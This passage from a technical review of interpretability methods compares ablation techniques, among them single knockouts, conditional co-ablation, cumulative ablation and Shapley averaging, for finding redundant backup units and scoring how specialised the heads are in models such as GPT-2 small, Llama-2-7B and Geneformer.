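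The repair tests on four kinds of head also provide modest evidence. Growth and repair were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 tests, but the correlation averaged only 0.12.

A bigger restriction is that the researcher must already know which units are primary. If the network compensates for the loss of either a primary unit or its backup, single knockouts may identify neither. Measuring direct effects can identify a starting set when the primary units write the answer directly, as the name movers do, but it doesn't help much with units that only prepare input for others.

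### When the joint damage is less than the sum

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, measured interactions in a very different kind of transformer. Geneformer reads the genes active in a cell as if they were words in a sentence. Kendiukhov picked eight sets of three features with related biological roles, such as cell division, and ablated every combination within each set in 200 cells. He measured the effect on features in a late layer as the average change divided by the spread, and then calculated

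ratio = |effect of removing A, B and C| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

A ratio of 1 between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects would mean that the effects add up. Pairs had a median ratio of 0.74 in a companion study, and the seven triplets whose features shared a pathway averaged 0.59. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 measurements.

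Kendiukhov interprets the falling ratio as deepening redundancy. But when redundancy hides damage in a single knockout, removing the parts together does more damage than the separate removals combined. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage. A ratio below 1 resembles the third toy network, where both units are necessary. Each triplet contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an earlier feature could have provided input to a later one. If removing any one of three features in a chain breaks the whole chain, the ratio is one third, even though none of the features is redundant.

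The absolute values also push the ratio down. If A raises a later feature by 1 and B independently lowers it by 1, removing both has no net effect, so the ratio is 0 even though A and B don't interact. Effects that add up exactly can easily produce a ratio below 1, but never one above it. Kendiukhov's results therefore show that summing single effects would overstate the joint effect. They provide little evidence that backups are hiding damage, and eight triplets are too few to rule out backups elsewhere in the model.

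### Removing more and more units

A researcher who doesn't know which units are the main ones can rank all the units in a layer and remove them cumulatively. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) did this in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* because removing single neurons from their image classifiers often had almost no effect. They ranked neurons by measures such as mutual information, which is how much a neuron's activity reveals about the class of the image.

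One of Amjad and colleagues' networks had hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. In the third layer, about 70 neurons were active. Removing them destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others did almost nothing. In the fourth layer, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons to destroy that ability, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. The fourth layer was evidently very redundant, which a single knockout would not have revealed.

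Cumulative ablation requires only about one run per removal, but the results depend on how the neurons are ranked. When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of a whole network together, informative neurons looked unimportant. Neurons in later layers tend to be more informative and more redundant, so removing the least informative neurons first mostly destroyed the first layer. When neurons were compared within a single layer, the informative ones usually did matter more.

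They also give two examples in which ranking neurons one at a time misleads. In the first, two neurons always have the same output, so both rank highly, although the network could manage with only one if it adjusted that neuron's outgoing weights. In the second, two neurons are each either on or off, and an image belongs to the first class if exactly one is on (an exclusive-or). Neither neuron alone gives any information about the class, but together they determine it.

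A single knockout would detect that each neuron matters in the second example. If we fix one neuron at 0, the network's answer depends only on the other and is right half the time, which is chance for two classes. Fixing both at 0 does no further damage. The joint damage is therefore half the sum of the individual damages, as in the third toy network, although the neurons are not redundant. A single knockout fails on the first example if the later units need only one of the two copies.

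### Keeping one unit and removing its peers

Singh and colleagues found redundancy among induction heads by switching off all but one head in a layer. This tests whether a unit is enough for the task, whereas an ordinary knockout tests whether the unit is necessary. The method requires one run per unit, and a specialisation score could be calculated from the performance that remains on each of two tasks. But it would miss both neurons in the exclusive-or example, since neither works alone. In a large model, removing most of a unit's peers may also disrupt other units it depends on.

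Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, removed peers on a larger scale. They looked for the parts of GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B that continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. In GPT-2 small, they kept removing heads and MLP layers while at least 80% of the margin between the next item and the last one remained. Removing any one of the four most important heads from the resulting circuits then reduced performance by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task. In Llama-2-7B, removing one head from the numerals circuit reduced performance by 57%.

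The full Llama-2 model was much harder to break. It could mostly still continue simple sequences such as "1 2 3" until Lan and colleagues had removed 40 to 80 of its 1,024 heads. They suggest that the sets of heads they found may contain many backup circuits.

The contrast is striking, but the two experiments used different ablations and different measures. The isolated circuits were tested by replacing outputs with averages from scrambled sequences and measuring the margin, while the full model was tested by setting outputs to zero and counting wrong answers. A margin can shrink by 57% without changing the answer. Pruning can also discard one of two interchangeable heads, as ACDC does with edges, which makes the remaining head look indispensable.

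In the full-model tests, removing three heads broke 37% of answers to questions such as which month it will be after a given number of months, compared with 13% for three random heads. An accuracy score would suggest that these heads matter more for calendar questions than for counting. But the intact Llama-2 was much less secure on the calendar questions. It got only 43 out of 100 right, and Lan and colleagues tested the heads on those 43. A small loss could have changed many of those answers, while a similar loss on simple sequences would not have affected the accuracy score.

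### Checks on an ordinary knockout

The methods differ in how many runs they need and what they produce. The counts in the table are for one task on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and assume that three primary heads are already known. They exclude the intact run.

| Method | Runs | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single knockouts with direct effects | 144 | Two scores per head | Redundancy; heads that only prepare input |
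| Single knockouts with normalisation frozen | 144 | A score per head | Redundancy; responses of other units |
| Freezing one candidate after removing the primary heads | 142 | List of heads that respond | Heads that already do the same work |
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 | List of likely backups | Needs the primary heads |
| Keeping one head at a time | 144 | A score per head | Heads that need partners |
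| Cumulative ablation | Up to 144 | A damage curve for the group | Depends on the ranking |
| All single and joint knockouts of two heads | 10,440 | Pairwise interactions | Larger combinations |

Adding the second task that a specialisation score needs doubles the number of runs.

The easiest improvement is to report each head's direct effect beside the damage from removing it, because the intact run already provides the direct effects. A researcher can then calculate one specialisation score from the direct effects and another from the damage. If the two scores have opposite signs, the head contributes more directly to one task, but removing it does more damage to the other. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit before comparing direct effects with damage, so that an equal shift of all the logits doesn't count as damage.

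Freezing parts of the network helps to find where a difference comes from. Holding every later unit at its recorded output while letting the normalisation change shows how much the normalisation restores. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation's divisors during conditional co-ablation, the ROC-AUC for identifying known backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the other heads' average growth fell below zero, so normalisation had been obscuring the backups rather than creating them.

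Freezing individual heads is harder to interpret. With the name movers removed, holding the known backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57. Gong and colleagues found a loss of 0.90 for the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, and 1.97 for the eight whose activity most resembled the name movers'. The set with the larger loss contained only three known backups, so a larger loss doesn't mean a better list. Freezing a suppression head also lowers the margin, because it prevents the head from reducing its suppression. The loss shows that a head's response helped, but not whether the head is a backup or a suppression head that became less active.

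Avoiding zero ablation requires little beyond collecting reference outputs. In the same test, replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros raised the single-knockout ranking score from 0.603 to 0.753 and the conditional co-ablation score from 0.941 to 0.974. The best single-knockout ranking still scored well below the worst conditional one, so a better replacement value reduces one source of error but doesn't expose most of the backups. Calibrated doses give more control over how much signal an ablation removes, but they require matched pairs of inputs.

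### From backups to a specialisation score

Finding a backup doesn't show how specialised either unit is. Suppose heads P and Q carry the same signal for task A, and either one alone is enough to add the full 3 logits. On task B, P adds 1 logit and Q does nothing. Removing only P does no damage on A and 1 logit of damage on B, so its specialisation score is −1. Removing both heads does 3 logits of damage on A and 1 on B, for a score of 0.5, but this score measures the specialisation of the pair, not of either head.

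One way to divide the joint damage is to average the effect of removing P with Q present and with Q absent. P's average effect is 1.5 on task A (the average of 0 and 3) and 1 on task B, so its score is (1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1) = 0.2. Gong and colleagues mention an existing method, Neuron Shapley, which averages a unit's effect over many sets of missing units. A network with 144 heads has far too many such sets to test them all, so a researcher would have to test a sample.

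The averaged score also measures something slightly different from a knockout. A full Shapley calculation removes half of the other units on average, so it measures P's importance across many badly damaged networks. A knockout measures it in the intact network, where losing P does no harm on task A. The ordinary knockout is therefore the right test of whether it is safe to delete P alone. Finding out what P can do requires knowing what happens when Q is gone.
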